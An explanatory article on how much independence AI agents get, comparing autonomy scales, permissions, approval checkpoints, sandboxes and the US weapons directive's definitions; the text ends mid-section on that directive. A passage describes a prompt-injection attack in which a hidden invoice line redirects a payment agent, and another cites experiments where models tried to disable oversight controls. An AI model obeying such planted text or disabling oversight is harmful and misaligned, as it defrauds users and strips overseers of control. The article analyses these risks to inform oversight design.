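# Autonomous and semi-autonomous AI agents: delegation, permissions and human control

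## What "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "permission" mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps to pursue a goal someone has set. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do more than produce text, such as running a command, reading a mailbox or making a payment. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. People who build, sell and regulate agents call some "fully autonomous" and others "semi-autonomous", depending on how much they do without a person.

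The terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" are older than language models, but neither they nor "agent" has a standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. An assistant that waits for approval before every step fits Anthropic's definition more easily than OpenAI's.

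### One task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to find the electrician's invoice in her mailbox, file it with the accounts and pay it. The agent does this in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat, and does not count a system without it as an agent.

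The model only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. The model receives the owner's request and a list of available tools, then writes a call to the mail-search tool. The harness runs the search and adds the result, say four messages, to the model's input. The model picks the most likely message and calls the tool that opens attachments, which gives it an amount, a due date and an account number. It calls the filing tool to save the document, then the payment tool to send the money. The harness returns the bank's confirmation as text, the model writes a short report to the owner, and the loop ends. If the search had found nothing, the model could have tried the electrician's company name or the spam folder on its next turn.

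### When it must ask, and what it can reach

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without human involvement, which depends on when it must stop and ask its owner. Its authority is the set of actions it could take if it never stopped to ask. That set is determined by its tools and its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other services accept from it).

An owner who wants no surprise payments can leave the agent's payment tool in place and have the harness hold every payment until she approves it, which lowers the agent's autonomy at that step. Or she can remove the tool and let the agent sort invoices all night without asking her anything. With the first arrangement, she can still release the money with one careless click, a risk that removing the tool eliminates.

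*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), one of two recent scales for AI agents, treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from what the agent is able to do. It calls what the agent is able to do "agency" and ties it largely to the agent's tools. Its example of high autonomy with little agency is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. Its example of the opposite is an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) works through all four combinations of high and low autonomy and agency for public offices and other regulated settings.

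| | Little reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **A person drives or approves each step** | "Baseline" in Safin and Balta: a person supplies a document, the model returns a summary, and the person carries it to the next system | "Supertool": a person triggers each step, and the agent then updates a database record or sends a formal notice |
| **The agent runs unattended** | The calculator agent in Feng and colleagues; also the "autonomous monitor", which scans new legislation and posts briefings but cannot change any official record | "Transformative agent": the agent carries out a whole procurement and writes to official records at every step, while a person monitors |

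Feng and colleagues say that the two can vary independently. Safin and Balta agree, but argue that nobody can sensibly choose one without considering the other. The less often a person checks, the fewer errors that person catches, so the agent's reach has to shrink to what the model handles reliably alone. They illustrate this with a set of curves but say they assume no formal relationship behind them, so this is a good argument rather than a measurement. They add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A bank transfer is no easier to reverse because the owner approved it, but a payment that the agent only drafts, and that sits in the bank's queue until morning, can still be cancelled before then.

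A risk score can measure autonomy and permissions separately but hide the difference in its final result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades an agent from one to three on twelve dimensions, including separate ones for autonomy, "action authority" and "system reach". A three on any dimension puts the agent in the top risk tier, so the unattended calculator lands in the same tier as the agent that runs a procurement. The rule is deliberately cautious, to keep averages from hiding a serious risk, but a manager who sees only the final tier cannot tell which kind of agent she has.

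In at least one field, researchers have been much slower to give AI systems permission to act than to build capable ones. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems for keeping online services running in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and only two can make changes. Both of those are limited to a restricted set of actions, and neither has controlled evidence of results in live production. The audit graded each system by what it did in its evaluation and left out general coding agents, so the count describes published research and is a poor guide to what companies run.

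### Permission, approval, delegation

Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on someone's behalf. The owner delegates when she connects her mailbox and bank account to the agent and types the request.

A permission lets an agent take a kind of action or access a resource, and something outside the agent enforces it. For example, a mail service may let an agent read messages but block it from sending them. Services usually write such limits into the agent's credential as named "scopes". An approval is a person's yes or no to one proposed action or plan before the agent carries it out, whereas a permission stands until someone withdraws it. In ordinary English, "permission" can mean either. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, wanted users to feel sure that agents would take no expensive action "without explicit permission", which this section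 would call approval.

What triggers a request for approval also matters. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, where the agent stops because it judges that it should. A checkpoint before every payment lets the owner catch a wrong invoice that looks fine to the agent. Escalation would miss that invoice, but it spares the owner dozens of unnecessary requests. Some products replace the person with software, often another model, that allows or blocks the action.

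An instruction is neither a permission nor an approval. If the owner writes "never pay more than 500 euros" in her request, she influences what the model is likely to do, but the payment tool will still accept 5,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes what an agent can do from what it may do. It writes $K_g$ for everything that agent $g$ can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment. What the agent may do is its effective authority, which stays within the ceiling that its principal, the party it acts for, declares. Neither technical ability nor a role assigned in words increases that authority. Assigning a role does not shrink $K_g$ either. A model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to put together a valid order to a stockbroker, and the order fails only because a control outside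 the model blocks it. The paper uses "authority" to mean what the rules allow, which can differ from what the credentials make possible. Once software outside the agent enforces the rules, the agent can no longer use its credentials to exceed them.

Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its present task needs. *Artificial Id* (2026) applies this rule to credentials. It proposes that a credential express the agent's own authority instead of copying every permission its user has, although many people would find it quicker to log the agent in as themselves. The paper would limit the agent's authority by resource, type of action, time, budget and risk, and let someone revoke it independently. For the invoice, that might mean a credential that expires tonight and allows only read access to one mail folder and payments of up to 500 euros to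 known suppliers.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect, such as a copy of the accounts folder with a dummy bank account. Mistakes there do little harm, but the agent can't pay the electrician from a dummy account, so anyone who wants it to complete the whole task has to give it some access outside the sandbox.

Prompt injection is the main reason these distinctions matter for security. It is text placed in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone else's instructions instead of its user's. The electrician's invoice might include a line in tiny type saying that the bank details have changed, and telling the reader to pay a new account and forward the last twelve invoices to a given address. The model receives that line through the same channel as the amount and the due date, and it may comply. Norman worried about a similar attack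 in the 1990s. He had seen a demonstration in which an email carried an agent that asked permission, searched the recipient's address book and sent the information back, and he asked what would happen if the request were deceptive.

The mail service's block on sending still works during this attack because the service never reads the invoice. A checkpoint works if the owner looks at the account number before she clicks. Escalation is the weakest of the three controls because it relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker has misled.

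### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about oversight often place the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Liu and colleagues use the first two terms and describe the third case. With a human in the loop, the agent needs a person for every action. With a human on the loop, the agent acts and a person can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the agent operates without real-time oversight, so its owner might learn about a payment only when she reads her bank statement.

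Finer gradings go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its abstract already speaks of human supervisory control of "semiautonomous systems". The report's ten levels of automation became the standard reference, mostly through a shortened list that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint and criticise. Applied to the single step of paying the invoice, the shortened list runs like this:

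| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the owner decides and pays |
| 2 | Lays out all the ways to pay |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out that suggestion if the owner approves |
| 6 | Gives the owner a limited time to veto, then pays |
| 7 | Pays, then always informs her |
| 8 | Pays, and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | Pays, and informs her only if it decides to |
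| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

Up to level 5, the owner is "in the loop", so no money is spent without her approval. At level 6 she is "on the loop" and has a limited time to veto a payment, provided she is watching when that time starts. From level 7, the agent spends the money before she learns of it, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of Sheridan and Verplank's original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. The invoice task has at least four such steps, and the agent could operate at level 10 when searching and level 5 when paying. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

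Lewis (1998), in *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, approached autonomy from the user's side, starting from Norman's seven-stage model of how a person uses a computer: set a goal, form an intention, specify a plan, execute it, perceive the result, interpret it, and evaluate it against the goal. According to An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, Lewis's semi-autonomous agent automates every stage except setting the goal and forming the intention. In the example given, the user enters preferences into a price-comparison system, which searches several databases and returns the good offers. This definition draws a clear boundary between the user's role and the agent's, and it doesn't depend on whether the user approves the agent's actions.

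Most writers do not distinguish autonomous agents from semi-autonomous ones. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, a chapter Erickson wrote at Apple in the 1990s, gave one meaning of "agent" as "an autonomous or semi-autonomous computer program". *What is Agentic AI?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still defines agentic AI as systems that act as "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents". Covering both is fine for a glossary, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which kind she has bought.

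### What the label leaves out

In its most independent form, the invoice agent finds, files and pays invoices unsupervised while the owner who typed the request is asleep. On Lewis's definition it is semi-autonomous, because the owner set the goal and formed the intention. On the scale in Liu and colleagues it is fully autonomous, because nobody oversees it in real time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency (2026)* would not call it autonomous at all. That paper reserves the word for an agent over which no one retains authority, and calls an agent "delegated" as long as an owner can revoke or override its goals, however long it runs alone. None of the three is mistaken, because Lewis classifies agents by who set the goal, Liu and colleagues by whether someone is supervising, and the 2026 paper by whether someone can revoke the agent's goals.

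Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency DARPA. Some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so an observer might call them semi-autonomous. If the task is only to follow an empty road, the same cars are fully autonomous. They conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues take the same view fifteen years later in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026). They make an agent's level of autonomy depend on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, and they separate the authority to carry out a task from the authority to start a new one.

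A useful description of an agent has to specify which decisions stay with a person, and the term "semi-autonomous" doesn't. Users notice when this is unclear. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

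The description also has to say who or what enforces the limit. Two firms could each sell a "semi-autonomous" payment agent that checks with the owner before it pays. In one, the harness blocks the payment tool until the owner approves the payment. In the other, the model is only instructed in the prompt to ask first. The owner would usually see no difference between them, but if the model doesn't ask, only the first agent is prevented from paying.

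## Two proposed scales for AI agents, and the argument against full autonomy

In 2025, two groups of researchers each proposed five numbered levels to replace loose labels such as "semi-autonomous". Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, graded systems by how much of the running program the model controls, and argued that nobody should build systems at the top level. Three researchers at the University of Washington graded agents by how much they leave for the user to do. Both groups call their top level fully autonomous, but an ordinary coding agent reaches that level on the Hugging Face scale and not on the Washington one.

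### Who controls the program

In ordinary software, the developer decides which steps run and in what order. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems by how much of this the model decides instead. The right-hand column below applies the paper's levels to the invoice task.

| Level | What the model determines | Who controls what | With invoices |
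|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The person controls everything | The model summarises an invoice and the program prints the summary |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Person: how functions work. System: when they run | The model marks an invoice "pay" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Person: what the functions do. System: how they run | The model fills in the amount and account number |
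| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | Person: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | The model searches, files and pays in a loop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it also runs | System | The model writes its own script to reconcile the accounts, and runs it |

The owner's invoice agent is one level below the top, even if it pays bills all night while she sleeps, because a developer wrote every tool it uses. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues draw the line there for a security reason. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. A model that writes its own code can get around such restrictions in ways no developer foresaw.

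The paper's introduction describes the top level more narrowly, as systems "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The table omits the last three words, which can change whether a system counts as fully autonomous. For example, a model that writes and runs Python in a sealed sandbox, with no network and a dummy copy of the accounts, is fully autonomous by the table, but it can't get past the limits its developer set. The paper leaves open what counts as a predefined constraint, and whether a line in the prompt would qualify.

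### Why ceding control should raise risk

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people cede to a system, the more risk they run. To reach this conclusion, they collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm they do from research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They distilled the recurring selling points into fourteen values, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, then reasoned about how each value is affected as a system moves up the levels.

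Some risks, such as false statements that look true, come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. For other values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent gives more help, for example, but also comes closer to replacing a worker. They found that the risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy.

If a model that only summarises an invoice gets the amount wrong, the owner can check the summary against the invoice. An agent working in a loop carries the wrong amount into later steps before anyone looks. Suppose a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. A fifty-step task then succeeds with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. A reviewer who catches and fixes half the errors raises this to $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. These numbers are invented, and the calculation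 leaves out failures that the agent notices and repairs, but it shows why removing the reviewer does more harm as tasks get longer.

Their other mechanism concerns guardrails, which cover only the actions people thought of when writing them. An agent that can combine systems in new ways or write new programs keeps adding to the actions it might take, and the guardrail doesn't cover these additions. Trust makes both problems worse, because when a system is usually right, its user has little reason to check it the one time it is wrong.

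Mitchell and colleagues base all of this on reasoning, without measuring harm. They did not count incidents at each level or compare the harm done by the same agent under more and less human control. Some of their judgements about individual levels also go too far. They write in their appendix that a fully autonomous agent acts on fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction", yet a programmer can read and test the scripts that a coding agent writes. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", although they list the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit in the same appendix.

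The argument is strongest when only the human checks change. If the owner stops reviewing payments but her agent keeps its mailbox and bank access, mistakes she would have caught go through. The argument is much weaker as a comparison between different agents. The unattended calculator from the previous section has more autonomy than a payment agent that asks first, but it can do far less damage. The argument also depends on the person catching more errors than she introduces. Measurements from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now provide evidence about how useful people's checks are.

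Mitchell and colleagues close with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were incoming. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared one warning system with another. The incident is a good argument for keeping a person between a warning and a launch. It gives little support for drawing the line at systems that write code, because the danger did not come from software writing new code.

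### What is left for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The user is the person or other agent that makes the initial request. They name each level after the user's role, and each level comes with controls that the developer has to provide.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
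| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | User-managed planning; invocation or approval before actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on expertise and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
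| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approval requests; conditions for them that the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

The role names are easy to confuse with those in other scales. For example, the "consultant" is the AI in a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent discuss alongside this one.

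To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed and change only the user's role. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1, the user does the research. The agent suggests search queries when she opens a browser and completes her code when she opens an editor. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which she edits. She does the data analysis and gives the agent the reading. When it hits a paywall, it notifies her, and she decides to skip that article. She can take over its work at any moment.

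At level 3, she may no longer be able to take over. She can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask for a new plan, but the agent makes the changes. At level 4, the agent shows her the plan only for information. It chooses the datasets itself and asks her for a password, or to confirm a report format it has already picked. The level 3 agent would have asked what she wanted from the report. At level 5, she types the request and gets a finished report with figures. If she dislikes the direction the agent is taking, she can only switch it off.

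The same model could be used at all five levels. A very capable agent can consult its user constantly, and a weak one can run alone if its task is narrow and simple. Feng and colleagues also placed products on the scale, including OpenAI's Operator at level 2.

They separate autonomy from agency, which is close to what the previous section called authority, because developers adjust the two in different ways. Adding an approval step lowers autonomy, while removing a tool lowers agency. Earlier writers, including Mitchell and colleagues, often used the two words interchangeably. Someone who does that may add an approval step when it would be better to remove a tool.

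Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they do not rule it out. They would consider it where developers can demonstrate that user intervention makes the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to follow. They would also consider it in a closed environment, such as a simulation or a sandbox, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. A closed environment is easier to accept, because a developer can check that it is isolated before the agent starts. Showing that intervention makes results worse requires a fair comparison of results with and without the user, and a developer who wants to avoid paying for human review has an obvious motive to reach that conclusion.

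### One coding agent on both scales

Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on some orders, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the code, makes a plan, writes a script that reproduces the bug, and writes a fix. The harness pauses before each command and runs it only if the programmer approves.

Mitchell and colleagues' table classes this agent as fully autonomous, since the model creates and executes new code. The table lists the system as being in control, although the programmer can refuse every command, and it doesn't take approval into account. The wording of their introduction suggests a different classification, because required approval before each command looks very much like a predefined constraint. The programmer also has some control over the agent, and they say that semi-autonomous systems, which "retain some level of human control", have a better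 balance of risk and benefit.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent seems to fit best at level 4, with the strictest possible approval settings. Its user mostly answers requests, as at level 4, though a level 4 agent normally asks only about consequential actions. Approval before actions is one of the controls for level 1, but a level 1 user also does the planning, and here the agent plans. The agent can't be at level 5, where the user has no say apart from the off switch. It is hard to place because the scale combines who makes the plan with who approves the steps, and here the agent makes the plan while the user approves the steps.

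A developer who took the table literally would not release the agent. She could not bring it down a level by replacing free command execution with two fixed functions, one that edits files and one that runs the shop's existing tests, because the model could write new code into a test file and then run the tests. To keep the model from running its own code, she would have to remove most of what makes a coding agent useful.

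A regulator who adopted the table would only need to check whether a system executes code that the model wrote. This test would classify almost every coding agent as fully autonomous, whether or not anyone approves its commands. Under the introduction's definition, many of those agents might not count as fully autonomous, but an inspector would have to examine the constraints on each one.

Under Feng and colleagues' scale, the developer can release the agent, and most of her work goes into the approval step. She has to make sure the harness enforces it, let the programmer set its conditions, and find a way to stop the programmer from clicking yes without reading. Feng and colleagues call this last problem "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave it unsolved. A regulator would ask for evidence that the agent stays at its stated level, and would demand more of agents at higher levels. Liu and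 colleagues have already built the five levels into their risk framework for companies, with stricter governance as autonomy rises.

An agent's level of autonomy could also affect who pays for the damage it causes. The European think tank interface argues that responsibility should shift towards developers and others upstream once an agent's autonomy significantly limits the user's control. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer when the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. By that reasoning, a programmer who approves each command would carry more responsibility than someone who only watches. A company would then have a reason to add approval requests that protect it more than they protect the user.

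Whether fully autonomous agents exist yet depends on the scale used. Lassiter and Bent write that none are in operation. According to the table, any agent that writes and runs a script already counts as fully autonomous, and Feng and colleagues place two research systems at level 5 of their own scale.

### Checking that an agent is at its stated level

An autonomy level on a product page is only the seller's claim. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to developers. Each certificate would give the highest level at which an agent may operate with a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

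The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence and argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The outside body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or tell the developer to revise the agent or the case. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, she would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might get a quicker review.

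For the tax bug, the developer would need to show that no command runs without the programmer's approval, including commands inside a script she has already approved. If she connected the agent to the shop's live customer database a month later, the certificate would rightly lapse even though the approval step hadn't changed, because a command she approves could now delete real orders.

Certificates might also help people who build multi-agent systems. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

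The certifying body still needs a way to test how much an agent depends on its user, since ordinary benchmarks measure only whether it completes tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI, stands by to help. The tester sets a success threshold $T$ and first runs the agent without help. If it falls short, she runs it again, allowing the kind of help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it passes. She then uses a log of the help it received to settle the level. If $p_k$ is the pass rate with help up to that of level $k$, the result is roughly the highest $k$ for which $p_k \geq T$.

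Here is how that might work with a threshold of 80 per cent for a different coding agent, which can run commands without approval. The pass rates are invented.

| Round | What the standby user may do | Pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 58% | Not level 5 |
| 2 | Approve or reject proposals | 71% | Not level 4 |
| 3 | Also supply expertise and preferences | 86% | Level 3 |

Placing an agent at level 1 this way takes five rounds. Testers can save time by starting at the level they expect, then reducing the help if the agent passes or increasing it if the agent fails.

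The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 70 per cent the same agent would be at level 4, and at 50 per cent it would be at level 5. A developer who wanted a low level on her certificate would ask for a high threshold. The result also depends on the standby user, because an expert in tax software will rescue more runs than a novice.

A deeper problem is that the test result depends on capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, but the test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. A careless agent that never asks anyone anything and often breaks things belongs at level 5 by design, since its user can only watch. But it fails the first round of the test, and the later rounds can't help because it has no way to receive help. The test works better for the agent with compulsory approval. When nobody is there to approve its commands, that agent runs none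 and scores zero. If it passes once someone can approve them, the test puts it at level 4, which matches its design.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the agent's orchestration code without running it. This code is the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools and its user. They grade it as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents in the system interact, how people stay in the loop, and what a person can observe.

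They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, where a few settings provide much of the information needed for grading. The `human_input_mode` setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and an application gets the higher grade if this is set to "never". It also gets the higher grade if it can run arbitrary code, or if it runs code directly on the host machine instead of in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. The same applies if its agents can exchange messages without a limit.

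Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the higher grade for actions, and seven got it for how little they involve people. Like the coding agent with the tax bug, GPT-Academic got the higher grade for actions, environment and interaction between agents, but the lower one for human involvement, because its agents always consult the user. Five separate grades show that the agent can do a great deal and that someone is supposed to be watching it, while a single level would have to average those grades or ignore some of them.

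Reading code takes few resources and can't set off a harmful action during the test. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, the question closest to authority. The AutoGen settings don't show everything an agent can do, because developers often add their own tools or a second framework.

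The settings can also mislead. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. The user then has only a limited time to object, although the setting seemed to require their approval. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent involved a person, but the agents that carried out the work did not. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge much the same limitation and suggest comparing their scores with tests on running agents. A certifying body would probably want to inspect the code to see whether the agent has an approval step, and run a trial to see whether users understand what they are approving.

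Most applications kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default so that its agents ran code outside the protective container. The defaults that a framework's developers choose can therefore influence the oversight of many agents built by other people.

### Objections to the scales

Hugging Face's own software is an awkward case for drawing the line at code-writing. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their levels from an article introducing smolagents, the company's library for building agents. The *smolagents documentation* has a similar table, which gives "Code Agents" the highest rating. The library offers two types of agent, and the default is the one that writes its tool calls in Python. Going by the table alone, the default is the kind of agent that four of the company's researchers think nobody should develop.

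They could answer that Python is sometimes only a format for tool calls. The library's other type of agent writes its tool calls in JSON, a plain data format. If the software that runs the Python accepts only calls to approved functions, an agent that writes Python can do little more than one that writes JSON. That is a fair defence, but it depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints", and it draws the dividing line by how an agent is constrained rather than by whether it writes code.

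The table also doesn't account for danger that involves no new code. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. This takes only an ordinary payment function, so an agent at the tool-call level could do it. A model that writes and runs sorting programs in a sealed sandbox is at the top of the scale, yet it can't spend any money.

Still, there is a reason to draw the line at code. Cihon and colleagues give code execution their higher grade for actions because it lets an agent take any action that software can perform, from using online services to controlling machinery. A developer knows roughly what an agent can do with a payment tool, but may not know what it can do with a command line on a machine with internet access. Code execution is therefore a useful quick warning sign of wide authority when the environment is open, but it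 is a poor basis for a ban because the environment may be closed.

The scale built on user roles has the opposite weakness, since it barely covers consequences. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil object that it gives organisations no method for assessing what an agent is capable of or what harm might follow from a given level. They propose one scale for what an agent can do and a second for how much autonomy the organisation allows it, with the first setting a ceiling on the second. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable, they choose a lower level of allowed autonomy. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

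On Zheng and colleagues' scales, an advanced coding agent has the second-highest capability grade, so an organization could let it pursue a goal without supervising each step. If a person must approve every command, the agent operates one level lower. They treat a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. Feng and colleagues' scale could give both agents the same level, since both might ask the same person for the same kind of approval. Zheng and colleagues applied their method to a data engineering agent at the company and deliberately held it below the level its capability would have allowed.

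Safin and Balta address the same difficulty by adding a five-level scale of agency. It runs from a model that only works on text it is given, through sandboxed tools, read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, up to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The tax-bug agent's level depends on where its commands run. The programmer approves each action with the same click, but the agent is at the second level when it tests a correction in a sandbox, the fourth when it prepares a draft change for a colleague to review, and the fifth when it records refunds in the shop's official accounts.

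Feng and colleagues have a partial defence against this, because they set out to describe the user's role and say that a developer's autonomy case could form part of a wider safety case. But in one of their own examples, they consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so once its user gives a simple approval. If thoughtless approval can erase the difference between two levels, a regulator needs to know how carefully users approve actions as well as the agent's level.

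### In defence of full autonomy

People who defend full autonomy don't all mean the same thing by it. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the first level achieves the objectives it is given, at the second it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. An agent that fixes a tax bug at a programmer's request is far from fully autonomous by this definition, however much code it writes. A reader can therefore agree that AI must not be fully autonomous in this sense and still reject the claim in Mitchell and colleagues' title.

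The most practical defence of full autonomy is that people slow things down, so removing them would speed up progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that this would make people redundant and take away their sense of value. That may be true, but progress could still be faster. A defender can accept these harms and propose ways to offset them. Adewumi and colleagues themselves describe one such proposal, which draws on earlier industrial revolutions and would combine automation with social insurance and retraining.

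Mitchell and colleagues note that other defenders of full autonomy hope strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality, and that some researchers see "complete agents" as a way to understand human intelligence. They also consider the view that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would be fully autonomous by nature and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. On that view, opposing full autonomy means opposing a goal that several companies openly pursue. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. Their reply doesn't settle whether that is possible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

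Hooker and Kim offer a more philosophical defence, based on Kant. They argue that an agent is truly autonomous only if it acts on universal moral principles, so a truly autonomous AI would be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues object that humans are autonomous and still wage wars, but a Kantian would reply that people who act wrongly are not acting autonomously in the relevant sense. The problem is that the argument redefines "autonomous". An agent that runs unattended with a company's bank details is autonomous in the engineer's sense, and nothing in Kant guarantees that it will act well.

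Defenders of full autonomy have a stronger case when they argue that safety training and testing could make an agent reliable enough to leave alone. Adewumi and colleagues counter with 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after the experimenters strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The experiments show that training had not removed this behaviour from those models, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or whether a person watching would have caught it.

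The main question is whether a person improves the result. Feng and colleagues' condition for level 5 at least makes this testable, since the same task can be run with and without the user and the results compared. The answer could well differ between tax software and a chemical plant, and it would also depend on what the person does. Adewumi and colleagues call for "responsible human oversight" but leave its form to developers and other stakeholders, case by case, so a company could claim to provide it by employing someone to approve every request.

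## The US weapons directive, where "semi-autonomous" is a defined term

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, defines "semi-autonomous" in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A weapon that fits the definition can skip a review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The directive depends on who chose the target, unlike some civil laws, which depend on whether a person took part in a decision at all.

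### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset in which an operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

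| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's role once the weapon is active | Nearest "loop" term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Possibly none, if the target is already chosen | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can intervene and stop an attack | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | None required | Out of the loop |

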